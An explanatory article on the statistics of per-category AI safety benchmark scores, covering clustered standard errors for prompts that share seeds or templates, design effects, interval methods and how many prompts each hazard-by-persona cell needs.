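# Clustered standard errors and prompt sample sizes for per-category AI safety estimates

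## What a per-category safety score estimates

A safety benchmark is a standard set of test prompts for measuring how often an AI model gives harmful answers. Its designers usually sort the prompts into hazard categories, such as self-harm, hate speech or weapons. For each category they publish a violation rate, the share of the model's answers that a judge marks as harmful. The judge may be a person or another model. Some designers also divide a category by persona, the kind of user a prompt represents, because a model may respond differently to typical, malicious and vulnerable users. A cell is one combination of hazard category and persona.

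Every violation rate has some uncertainty, because a different and equally reasonable set of prompts would have produced a somewhat different rate. Standard errors and confidence intervals measure this uncertainty, but the textbook formulas for both assume that prompts are independent. Benchmark prompts often aren't, because writers tend to make them in batches, by rewording one request several times or putting different requests into the same template. A model that refuses one prompt in a batch will tend to refuse the others. Clustered standard errors account for this correlation and are usually larger than the textbook ones. They also affect how many prompts a category or cell needs before its violation rate is informative.

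### From prompts to a violation rate

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe the usual sequence for a benchmark of general-purpose chatbots that the nonprofit MLCommons runs. Software sends the model a prompt and records the answer, with no follow-up conversation. The pair then goes to the judge, in this case several language models whose separate labels a fixed rule combines into one verdict. The verdict is "violating" or "nonviolating" under a written standard, which does not forbid whole topics: an answer may give information about suicide but may not encourage it. What remains is division:

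violation rate = violating answers ÷ all answers × 100%

For a hazard category, both counts include only the prompts that the designers assigned to that category, whatever kind of harm the answer contains. If a prompt about a living person's reputation elicits no defamation but some usable help with fraud, the violation still counts under defamation. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. A "defamation score" is therefore the rate of harmful answers of any kind to prompts written with defamation in mind.

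The rate for a cell works the same way, with the counts narrowed further to one persona. (AILuminate has two personas, one naive and one with some knowledge of how to mislead a model, but version 1.0 grades only whole categories.)

For example, a hypothetical benchmark has 12 hazard categories and three personas (typical, malicious and vulnerable), which makes 36 cells. For each cell, the writers took 20 original requests, called seed questions, and worded each in five ways to make 100 prompts. In one cell, the judge marks 8 of the 100 answers as violations, so the benchmark's table shows 8% for that cell.

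### These prompts, or prompts like them

The 8% is the exact rate in one run. When someone uses it to judge anything else, it becomes an estimate, and it could estimate either of two quite different things.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name these two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in February 2026 as AI 800-3. They use *benchmark accuracy* for performance on a fixed benchmark and *generalized accuracy* for performance on all the potential test items similar to those in it. They wrote about tests with right and wrong answers, but the same distinction applies to violation rates. The cell's benchmark violation rate is the model's chance of giving a harmful answer, averaged over these 100 prompts. One run only estimates this rate, since most models answer with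 some randomness and might produce 7 or 10 violations on another run. The generalized violation rate is the same average over the whole population of prompts that the 100 represent.

A developer who reruns the same 100 prompts after every update, to check that nothing has broken, needs only the score on those prompts. But a company deciding whether to put a chatbot in front of vulnerable users expects them to type other things, so the score on the benchmark's own prompts is of little interest to it in itself. MLCommons keeps the official AILuminate prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune a model to them, and it holds others in reserve to rotate in. These measures only make sense if the score is meant to apply to a wider population of prompts.

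The wider population is less clear than the definition suggests. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and all his formulas rest on this assumption. Nobody can sample from a list of everything a vulnerable user might type about self-harm, because no such list exists. In AILuminate, three suppliers wrote prompts to a specification, and MLCommons then drew its practice set and its official set at random from the same pool. The population that the statistics can reach is therefore something like "prompts that these writers, under these instructions, would have produced". This is much wider than the official set, and it is the population a user needs to consider to know whether the result would hold for a new batch of prompts. It is still narrower than real use. As Ghosh and colleagues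 point out, the prompts do not come from recorded conversations, so 8% is not the rate at which actual conversations go wrong, and no statistical error bar accounts for the difference.

### The standard error, and which rate it fits

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation that the estimate would have if someone repeated the evaluation many times with newly drawn prompts. For a violation rate p̂ from n independent prompts, Miller gives the usual formula:

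SE = √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

With 8 violations in 100 this is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 100) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

Miller also splits the variance of a single score into two parts. The first is the variation between prompts in the model's chance of violating, because some requests are harder to handle than others. The second is the randomness of the model's answer to a given prompt. Drawing new prompts introduces both kinds of variation, while rerunning the old prompts introduces only the second. The formula above includes both, so it gives the standard error of the generalized rate and overstates the uncertainty about the benchmark rate.

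The gap between the standard errors of the benchmark rate and the generalized rate depends on the model. Suppose that 16 of the 100 prompts each have an even chance of a harmful answer and the other 84 have none, so the expected count is 8. The standard error is 2.0 points across reruns of the same prompts and 2.7 points across new prompts. If instead eight prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do, every rerun gives 8%, so the standard error of the benchmark rate is zero, while that of the generalized rate is still 2.7 points. Extra answers to the same prompts reduce only the variation between reruns, so they help the benchmark rate more. With ten answers to each prompt in the 16-and-84 case, the standard error of the benchmark rate falls from 2.0 points to 0.6, and that of the generalized rate from 2.7 to 1.9.

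NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, illustrates the mismatch with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Evaluators commonly average the scores and divide their standard deviation by √n to get a standard error. The resulting intervals are much too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, though evaluators can narrow them by running each question several times. Which accuracy they estimate can change the conclusion of a comparison, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often don't make clear which one they are estimating, so readers can't tell whether the reported interval is appropriate.

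The NIST paper favours a third method, the generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI model. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. The evidence comes from simulations and from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The algebra also applies to violation rates, but the size of the gain may differ because none of the three is a safety benchmark.

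In NIST's comparison, the common formula produces intervals that are, if anything, too wide. But as Miller states, the formula is valid for generalized accuracy only when the questions are independent draws. Five wordings of one seed question in a safety benchmark are not independent, so the interval comes out too narrow.

### Intervals for one cell

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure whose intervals would contain the true rate 95% of the time over many repetitions of the evaluation. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. In a table of 36 cells, each with its own interval, about two intervals should miss their true rates even if the procedure is perfect.

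The simplest procedure takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where 1.96 is the point on the normal curve that leaves 2.5% in each tail. For the example, it gives 2.7% to 13.3%. This normal interval, also called the Wald interval, is unreliable for small rates, which are what safety benchmarks mostly produce. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, and found that coverage changes erratically. With 100 observations, the nominal 95% interval covers a true rate of 10.6% with probability 0.952, but a true rate of 10.7% with probability only 0.911. When the count is zero, the interval has no width, even though 100 harmless answers don't prove that harmful ones are impossible.

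The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, repairs most of this. Write x for the number of violations and z for 1.96:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) )

For x = 8 and n = 100, the formula gives an interval of 4.1% to 15.0%. The normal interval computes one standard error, from the observed rate, and uses it in both directions. Wilson's method computes a separate standard error for each possible true rate and keeps the rates that are within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed 8%. The standard error is 3.6 points for a true rate of 15.0% and 2.0 points for a true rate of 4.1%, which puts 8% at the 1.96 limit in both cases. Higher rates in this range have larger standard errors, so the interval extends further above 8% than below it.

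The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", is calculated from exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its lower end, 3.5%, is the true rate at which 8 or more violations would occur with probability 2.5%, and its upper end, 15.2%, is the rate at which 8 or fewer would. Its coverage never falls below 95% for independent prompts. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because its actual coverage can be well above 95%, and they advise against it unless the user needs the strict guarantee. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one that behaves much like it. Above 40, they find that these two and a simplified version of Wilson's perform similarly, and they prefer the simplified version only because it is easier to present.

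A cell with no observed violations can still have a true violation rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent prompts all produce harmless answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n when no violations are observed. For a cell of 100 prompts, the bound is about 3%.

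| Method | 8 violations in 100 | 0 violations in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.7% to 13.3% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 4.1% to 15.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.5% to 15.2% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Rule of three | does not apply | 0% to 3.0% |

(The rule of three gives the lowest non-zero bound because it spends the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, where the other methods allow 2.5% for each side.)

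Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to bound the rate of side effects that a trial did not observe. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as age bands, each with its own n. Cells are subgroups too. If all three cells of a hazard category have no violations, the 300 prompts together bound the category's rate at about 1%, but each persona's own bound is still 3%. AILuminate's top grade requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%. By the same rule, establishing that rate for one category would take about 3,000 independent prompts with no violations.

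Another medical source, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, warns that anyone applying the rule to a zero count should check how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients the trial had. In a safety benchmark, the judge detects the violations. A judge that misses harmful answers will produce cells with no recorded violations at any sample size, and 3/n then bounds only the rate of violations that this judge can detect. MLCommons designed AILuminate's judge to miss few violations and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return.

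### Facets, G studies and D studies

All the intervals above take n to be 100. The cell has only 20 seed questions, though, and the factor by which their shared wordings multiply the variance is the design effect. Educational testing met the same difficulty long ago. A pupil's essay mark depends on the topic, the examiner and the day, and a second examiner for the same essay is not worth as much as a second essay. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to deal with this, first in the 1960s and then at book length in 1972, and Robert Brennan's textbook of 2001 is the standard modern treatment. The theory gives the name *facet* to any condition of measurement that could have been different. For a safety cell the facets are the seed question, the wording or template, the judge, and the repetition, meaning which of the model's possible answers came up. A G study (G for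 generalizability) estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A D study (D for decision) takes those estimates and predicts the precision of designs that nobody has run yet. In the example, with one judge and one answer per prompt, the calculation has this form:

variance of the cell's rate = (variance between seeds) / 20 + (variance within seeds) / 100

A D study changes the denominators. For example, fifty seeds with two wordings each would still make 100 prompts, but the first term would shrink by more than half.

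The choice between benchmark and generalized rates also applies to each facet separately. Holding the seed questions fixed gives a rate for those seeds only, while treating them as a sample generalizes beyond them. The same choice applies to the judge. Ghosh and colleagues name prompt sampling, judge error and variation in the model's answers as the main sources of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores, and they think judge error is the largest. None of the intervals in the table accounts for judge error, because they all treat the judge's verdicts as fixed.

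Some AI evaluators already break variance down in this way. In NIST's analysis, the tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, their answers to any given question were more consistent, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Improving precision can therefore require more questions on the table task but more answers per question on the argument task, even though the averages are equal. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the theory to leaderboards for AI agents, fitting a statistical model to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks. One component of the statistical model is how much better an AI model does on some benchmarks than on others. This variation can reorder a leaderboard even when the AI models' average abilities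 stay the same.

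## How shared seeds and templates widen the error bars

Because the five wordings of each seed question tend to produce the same result, the 100 prompts in the running example carry less information than 100 independent ones. The general formula for the variance of a mean shows how much less:

Var(p̂) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if prompt i produces a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and the sums run over every pair of prompts, including each prompt paired with itself. A result's covariance with itself is its variance, σ², which for a yes/no result is p(1 − p). If the prompts are independent, the other covariances are zero, and the n remaining terms give nσ²/n² = σ²/n, the square of the textbook standard error. Prompts that share a seed usually have positive covariances, which the textbook formula omits, so its standard error is too small.

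### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller estimates the missing covariances from the results themselves, with a technique that social scientists developed for survey and regression data. He assumes that clusters are independent of one another but lets results within a cluster agree to any degree:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_{i,c} is the score on prompt i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score over all prompts. The triple sum multiplies each prompt's deviation from the average by that of every other prompt in the same cluster, then adds up the products. A product is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the average and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If scores in a cluster agree no more than they would by chance, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error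 remains, but if they agree perfectly, each cluster counts as one observation.

For example, if a data set has three seeds with four wordings each, and the model violates on three wordings of seed A and no others, the violation rate is 3/12, or 0.25.

| Seed | Results | Deviations from 0.25 | Sum of deviations | Sum of products, j ≠ i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
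| B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 four times | −1 | 0.75 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 four times | −1 | 0.75 |

The twelve squared deviations add up to 2.25, so the ordinary variance is 2.25 / (12 × 11) = 0.0170 and the ordinary standard error is 13.1 points. The products add up to 3.75, which contributes 3.75 / 144 = 0.0260. The total is 0.0431, and its square root gives a clustered standard error of 20.8 points.

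A shorter way to calculate the clustered variance is to square each cluster's sum of deviations, which produces all its squares and cross-products at once. The variance is then (2² + 1² + 1²) / 144 = 0.0417, and the standard error is 20.4 points. This differs slightly from the longer calculation because the main formula in Miller's paper divides the squared deviations by n(n − 1), while the derivation in the appendix divides them by n². With hundreds of prompts, this makes no practical difference.

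For the running example, the short route gives a clustered standard error of 2.2 points if the 8 violations fall on eight different seeds, slightly below the textbook 2.7. If five fall on one seed and three on another, it gives 5.5 points. The benchmark's table shows 8% in both cases, but in the second, that figure depends almost entirely on whether the writers happened to think of those two questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports that clustered standard errors on popular capability tests can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones.

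### Kish's design effect

Miller's formula needs results, so it can't help someone who is still deciding how many prompts to write. For planning, survey statisticians summarise the agreement within clusters in one number, the intraclass correlation ρ. This is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

ρ = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

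For yes/no results, ρ is the variance of the seeds' violation rates divided by p(1 − p), where each seed's rate is the average over all the wordings it could have had and p is the average rate across seeds. With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.3, the seed rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so most seeds must be close to zero and a few must be far above it. If one wording of a seed produces a violation, the probability that another does is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 36% here instead of 8%.

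The value of ρ depends on the model as well as the prompts, because two models may fail on different questions. An analyst with results in hand can estimate it from an analysis of variance. For clusters of m prompts, this compares the mean square between clusters (MSB) with the mean square within them (MSW):

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (m − 1)MSW)

In the three-seed data, MSB is 0.75 and MSW is 0.083, which gives ρ̂ = 0.67. An estimate from three seeds is very unreliable, and even with 20 seeds, ρ remains quite uncertain when only a few of them produce any violations.

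The design effect follows from ρ in two lines. Suppose every cluster has m prompts. Each of the n prompts then has m − 1 others in its cluster, and its covariance with each of them is ρσ². Putting these into the general formula gives

Var(p̂) = [nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which Leslie Kish set out in his 1965 book on survey sampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies it to text classifiers tested on several texts by each author. Testing on several wordings of each seed has the same structure. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

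At ρ = 0.3, the running example has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Its 100 prompts carry as much information as about 45 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 2.7 points to 4.0.

Each additional wording of the same 20 questions helps less than the last. With m wordings of each question, the effective sample size is 20m / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.3), which approaches 20/0.3, or about 67, as m grows.

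| Seeds | Wordings per seed | Prompts | Effective sample size | Standard error at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 6.1 points |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 31 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 3.4 points |
| 20 | no limit | no limit | 67 | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 | 3.1 points |

A hundred prompts from 50 seeds therefore give a more precise estimate than any number of prompts from 20 seeds. Rewordings are a poor substitute for new questions, though they may still be useful for other purposes, such as testing whether a model still refuses when the phrasing changes.

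When clusters differ in size, the larger ones widen the error bars disproportionately. The same derivation holds if m is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by n, which is the expected size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen prompt. Anglin follows Kish in using the plain average size instead, which is a reasonable approximation when sizes are similar. Suppose ten seeds have two wordings each and ten have eight. The average is still five, but m is 6.8, so the design effect is 2.7 instead of 2.2. If one seed has 43 wordings and the other 19 have three each, the design effect is 6.8 and the 100 prompts give about as much information as 15 independent prompts.

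Small correlations also matter when clusters are large. Cameron, Gelbach and Douglas Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, credit the economist Brent Moulton with pointing this out for regressions. Templates are the most obvious case in a safety benchmark, since a writer can insert dozens of requests into one template. With 50 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, which is higher than for the five-wording seeds with a ρ of 0.3.

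### Choosing what to cluster on

Prompts can share a seed, a template, a writer, a language or a hazard category, and results may be correlated within any of these groups. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues against the common instinct to cluster on whatever makes the standard error largest, on the theory that caution does no harm. Under this approach, the choice depends on whether researchers sampled whole groups and, in an experiment, whether they assigned treatments to whole groups. Correlation within groups is not enough to justify clustering. If someone draws individuals at random from a population and takes their average, the ordinary standard error is right, even if people in the same region closely resemble one another.

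A violation rate is an average with no treatment, so whether to cluster depends only on how the prompts were sampled. In the running example, another batch of prompts would have contained different seed questions, each in five wordings. This is cluster sampling, so the analyst should cluster the standard errors by seed.

If a benchmark's owners draw 100 prompts individually at random from a pool of 10,000, the ordinary standard error formula works for estimating the rate over that pool, even if many of its prompts share a seed. Estimating the rate beyond the pool, over prompts from other seeds, still requires clustering on the seed because the pool itself came from a limited number of seeds.

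Standard errors often don't need to be clustered on template. Suppose a benchmark uses five jailbreak templates, which are texts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, and the designers want to know how the model does against exactly these five. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same five, so differences between them are part of what the rate averages over and add nothing to its standard error. If the five are instead examples of the many templates that attackers might invent, they are a sample and clustering on them is necessary. The same reasoning explains why nobody clusters an overall score on hazard category. The designers chose which 12 categories to cover, and a new edition of the prompts would have the same 12.

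The results can't show which situation applies. In a 2017 version of their paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues simulated a treatment whose effect was +1 in half of 100 clusters and −1 in the other half. They sampled units at random from a population containing only those 100 clusters. Clustered standard errors were about seven times the ordinary ones (0.051 against 0.007). The 95% intervals built from them contained the true average effect in all 10,000 samples, while the ordinary intervals did so in 95% of them. If the 100 clusters had instead been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered errors would have been correct. The data could look the same in either case, so the analyst has to know how the sample was drawn.

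In an intermediate case, a benchmark uses 10 templates drawn at random from a catalogue of 40, and the catalogue is the population of interest. The sample then covers a quarter of the templates. Abadie and colleagues show for treatment effects that the correct variance in this case is a weighted average, with a weight of three quarters on the clustered variance and one quarter on the variance that would apply if every template were in the sample. The same weights hold when the estimate is a simple average.

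When one grouping is nested within another, Cameron and colleagues recommend clustering on the larger groups, because that allows for correlation at both levels. Seeds are nested within writers, for example, and AILuminate's prompts came from three suppliers. Clustering by supplier would leave only three clusters, which allow hardly any inference. It is also unnecessary if the population of interest is the prompts these three suppliers would have written under the same instructions. Generalising to other suppliers would require prompts from more of them, whatever formula is used for the standard errors.

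Repeated answers are nested within prompts, which are nested within seeds. If an analyst collects ten answers to each of the 100 prompts and treats all 1,000 as independent, the standard error is 0.9 points. Miller warns against this and instead averages the answers to each prompt before computing the standard error. Clustering then applies to these averages as it did to single answers. The true gain from repetition is modest. If half of the variance within seeds comes from the wording and half from the randomness of the model's answers, ten answers per prompt reduce the standard error from 4.0 points to 3.7.

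### Prompts that share a seed and a template

Many benchmarks put every seed question into every template, so each prompt shares its seed with some prompts and its template with others, and neither grouping is nested in the other. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) gives a parallel from schools, where results for two different students may be related because they have the same teacher. The paper also proves that, with enough clusters, clustering on an unneeded second grouping still gives the right variance.

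Cameron and colleagues' method takes three ordinary clustered variances and combines them:

V = V(seed) + V(template) − V(seed and template)

The two-way clustered variance is the variance clustered by seed plus the variance clustered by template, minus the variance clustered by the combination of the two. The subtraction is necessary because the first two variances both include pairs of prompts with the same seed and the same template. In a benchmark with one prompt per combination, the only such pairs are prompts paired with themselves, so the third variance is the unclustered one.

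Suppose the five wordings in the running example are really five templates, each applied to all 20 seeds. Suppose also that seeds account for 30% of the variance and templates for 10%. The variance of the rate is

0.0736 × (0.30/20 + 0.10/5 + 0.60/100) = 0.0030

where 0.0736 is p(1 − p). The standard error is 5.5 points, and the templates contribute more to it than the seeds do, despite their smaller share of the variance, because there are only five of them. If the five templates are the whole set of interest, the middle term disappears and the standard error is 3.9 points. Deciding what the templates represent therefore matters more here than most of the statistical refinements.

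Clustering only on the combination of seed and template is an easy mistake. If each combination has one prompt, every prompt is its own cluster, and the standard errors no longer account for correlation between prompts. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (Xu and Yap, 2024) shows that sampling on two dimensions differs from sampling combinations, because prompts that share only one of the two are still correlated.

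The formula can also be unreliable in small samples. If the four wordings in the three-seed data are four templates, the variance is 0.0417 + 0.0052 − 0.0156 = 0.0313. That gives a standard error of 17.7 points, below the 20.4 points from clustering on seeds alone, because the formula subtracts more than the templates add. The subtraction can even make the variance negative, though Cameron and colleagues found this to be infrequent and mostly confined to data with very few clusters and no real need for the second grouping. In that case they suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors, which is a sensible precaution for the three-seed data too. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, offer an alternative estimate that is positive by construction. Xu and Yap find that it is often larger than necessary in their simulations,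 but they also show that Cameron and colleagues' estimate can be too small in some finite populations.

### When there are few clusters

All the clustered formulas become accurate as the number of clusters, G, grows. Adding prompts to existing clusters doesn't help. When G is small, the variance estimate is too low on average, because the formula measures deviations from the sample's own mean, which is always closer to the data than the true rate is. The estimate also varies widely from sample to sample, since it depends on only G cluster totals.

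For the first problem, statistical packages multiply the clustered variance by about G/(G − 1). In the three-seed data, this raises the variance from 0.0417 to 0.0625, giving a standard error of 25 points. Applying the textbook formula for the standard error of a mean to the three seed rates (75%, 0% and 0%) gives the same result. This works whenever clusters are equal in size, so an analyst with 20 seeds of five wordings each can average each seed and apply the formula to the averages, without computing the triple sum.

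For the second problem, the usual remedy is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) describes this as standard practice when clusters are few. Together the two corrections widen intervals as follows:

| Clusters | t multiplier | Half-width compared with no correction |
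|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.2 times |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.1 times |
| 50 | 2.01 | 1.04 times |

Twenty seeds need only a small adjustment, but with three seeds the interval is 25% plus or minus 4.3 × 25 points, which covers every possible rate. Using five templates to represent a wider population is nearly as bad. In the crossed example above, the margin is 2.78 × 5.5, or about 15 points either side of 8%.

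When violation rates are small, a symmetric interval can extend below zero, as in the unclustered case. Anglin handles this by using Wilson's formula with an adjusted sample size. Following earlier work on surveys, she multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)². In the running example, this gives 45.5 × (1.96/2.09)², or about 40. Wilson's interval for a rate of 8% in 40 observations runs from 2.8% to 20.5%, compared with 4.1% to 15.0% for 100 independent prompts.

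Very uneven clusters cause trouble even when there are many of them. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) warns that the usual clustered variance may fail when one or a few clusters are oversized. The seed with 43 wordings is an example. The cluster jackknife is a better choice there. The analyst deletes one seed with all its wordings and recomputes the rate from the rest, repeating this for every seed. The variance is the sum of the squared differences between these rates and the full rate, multiplied by (G − 1)/G. In the three-seed data, the recomputed rates are 0%, 37.5% and 37.5%, and the standard error is again 25 points. The jackknife and the corrected formula agree only when clusters are equal in size. According to *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022), the jackknife tends to be more reliable,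 especially with very uneven clusters.

The cluster bootstrap replaces formulas with resampling. For the running example, it goes like this:

1. Draw 20 seeds at random from the 20 in the cell, with replacement, so that some seeds appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all five results for each seed drawn, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Compute the violation rate of this artificial sample.
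4. Repeat the first three steps at least 1,000 times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the rates as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Resampling seeds is essential, because resampling individual prompts breaks up the clusters and gives the standard error for independent prompts. Anglin also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples seeds and then the wordings within each selected seed. Its intervals are wider because it adds fresh variation within seeds to the variation between them. When seeds and templates are crossed, the pigeonhole bootstrap resamples the two separately and keeps the prompts that combine a selected seed with a selected template. Davezies and colleagues prove that it works in large samples.

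The cluster bootstrap doesn't make up for having too few clusters. With the three-seed data, only 27 ordered draws are possible, and the rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on how many times seed A is drawn. The standard deviation of the rate across all 27 draws is 20.4 points, the same as the clustered formula gives before the G/(G − 1) correction. The basic cluster bootstrap therefore has the same downward bias as the uncorrected formula.

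None of these methods works for a cell with no violations, because every deviation is zero, every bootstrap sample has a rate of 0%, and the data contain no information about ρ. Anglin's modification of the bootstrap avoids a zero-width interval by adding one artificial cluster with one success and one failure. For a cell, that would mean an extra seed with one violation and one harmless answer. The other option is to assume a value of ρ from similar prompts and apply the rule of three to the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.3, the upper bound for a cell of 100 prompts with no violations rises from 3% to about 6.6%.

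## How many prompts a hazard-by-persona cell needs

A benchmark designer who asks for "stable" results may want a narrow confidence interval for each cell, a ranking of hazard categories that new prompts wouldn't change, or pass and fail grades that wouldn't flip. These goals can require very different numbers of prompts. Suppose every seed has five wordings and ρ is 0.3. With 50 prompts in a cell and a pass mark of 10%, a model with a true violation rate of 40% will fail almost every time, even though the 95% interval extends about 20 points on each side. But two cells with true rates of 8% and 8.5% will appear in the wrong order about 39% of the time, even with 1,000 prompts in each.

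### Planning for a narrow interval

The half-width of a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors. To reach a half-width of h, a designer needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) × D / h²

prompts, where p is the expected violation rate and D is the design effect. At a rate of 8%, a half-width of 5 points takes about 114 independent prompts. With five wordings per seed and ρ = 0.3, D is 2.2 and the number rises to about 250, which means 50 seeds. A half-width of 3 points takes about 315 independent prompts or 695 clustered ones, and 695 in each of 36 cells comes to some 25,000. The running example, with 100 prompts per cell, gets ±7.9 points.

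| Expected rate | ±5 points, independent | ±5 points, clustered | ±3 points, independent | ±3 points, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 31 | 70 | 84 | 185 |
| 8% | 114 | 250 | 315 | 695 |
| 20% | 246 | 545 | 683 | 1,505 |
| 50% | 385 | 850 | 1,068 | 2,350 |

The designer has to guess both p and ρ in advance, and wrong guesses can make the estimate less precise than planned. A cell of 250 clustered prompts gives ±7.4 points instead of ±5 if the rate turns out to be 20%, and ±5.8 if the rate is 8% but ρ is 0.5. A pilot helps less with ρ than with p because ρ is hard to estimate from a few seeds, so it's sensible to plan with a fairly high value of ρ.

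A fixed half-width is also a poor target for very low rates. At 2%, ±3 points covers everything from zero to more than double the rate. If the designer wants a half-width of half the rate, the number of prompts goes up as the rate goes down: about 390 clustered prompts at 8%, but 1,660 at 2%. (A cell with no violations at all needs a target for its upper bound instead.)

The formula assumes a symmetric interval, but Wilson's interval extends further above the observed rate than below it. With 250 clustered prompts and an observed rate of 8%, it runs from 4.3% to 14.5%. The upper end probably matters more for a safety benchmark, and lowering it to 13% takes about 385 prompts.

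### Whether the ranking would survive new prompts

Suppose that a designer wants to rank the 12 hazard categories by how often a model gives harmful answers to vulnerable users. The ranking will hold up if the true rates are far apart compared with the errors in measuring them. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, describes a measure of this, the dependability coefficient:

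Φ = σ²(c) / (σ²(c) + σ²(Δ))

Here σ²(c) is the variance of the categories' true rates and σ²(Δ) is the error variance, or the squared standard error. Φ is close to 0 when the differences between the observed rates are mostly noise and close to 1 when they mostly reflect differences in the true rates.

Brennan uses the coefficient Φ for the level of the scores and Eρ² for their order. Eρ² leaves out any error that moves all scores together. For example, if every pupil answers the same unusually hard essay question, all their marks go down but their order need not change. In Brennan's example of a writing test, Φ is 0.68 and Eρ² is 0.74. Hazard categories usually have their own seed questions, so they share little error and the two coefficients are about the same. The coefficients can differ more if the writers use the same template in every category, since an unusually effective template would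 raise all the rates.

If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across categories, and the standard error is 4.0 points as in the running example, then Φ is 0.61. Evaluators often aim for 0.8, which requires a standard error half as large as the standard deviation of the true rates. In this example, the standard error would have to be 2.5 points, which takes about 260 clustered prompts per cell. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reaching 0.8 takes about 1,620 prompts per cell.

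Even when Φ is 0.8, the ranking could change considerably with a new set of prompts. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the new set keeps the order of two randomly chosen categories with probability 1/2 + arcsin(Φ)/π, which is about 80% when Φ is 0.8, compared with 50% by chance. Raising Φ also gets harder as it increases. Brennan calculates that raising a coefficient from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more test items, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

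Φ depends on the spread of the true rates, so it doesn't measure the prompts alone. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows this effect in KR-20, the form that Eρ² takes for yes/no items, using simulated verdicts on short answers. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, average KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. Likewise, a model that is equally safe in every category will have a Φ near zero however carefully the designer measures its safety.

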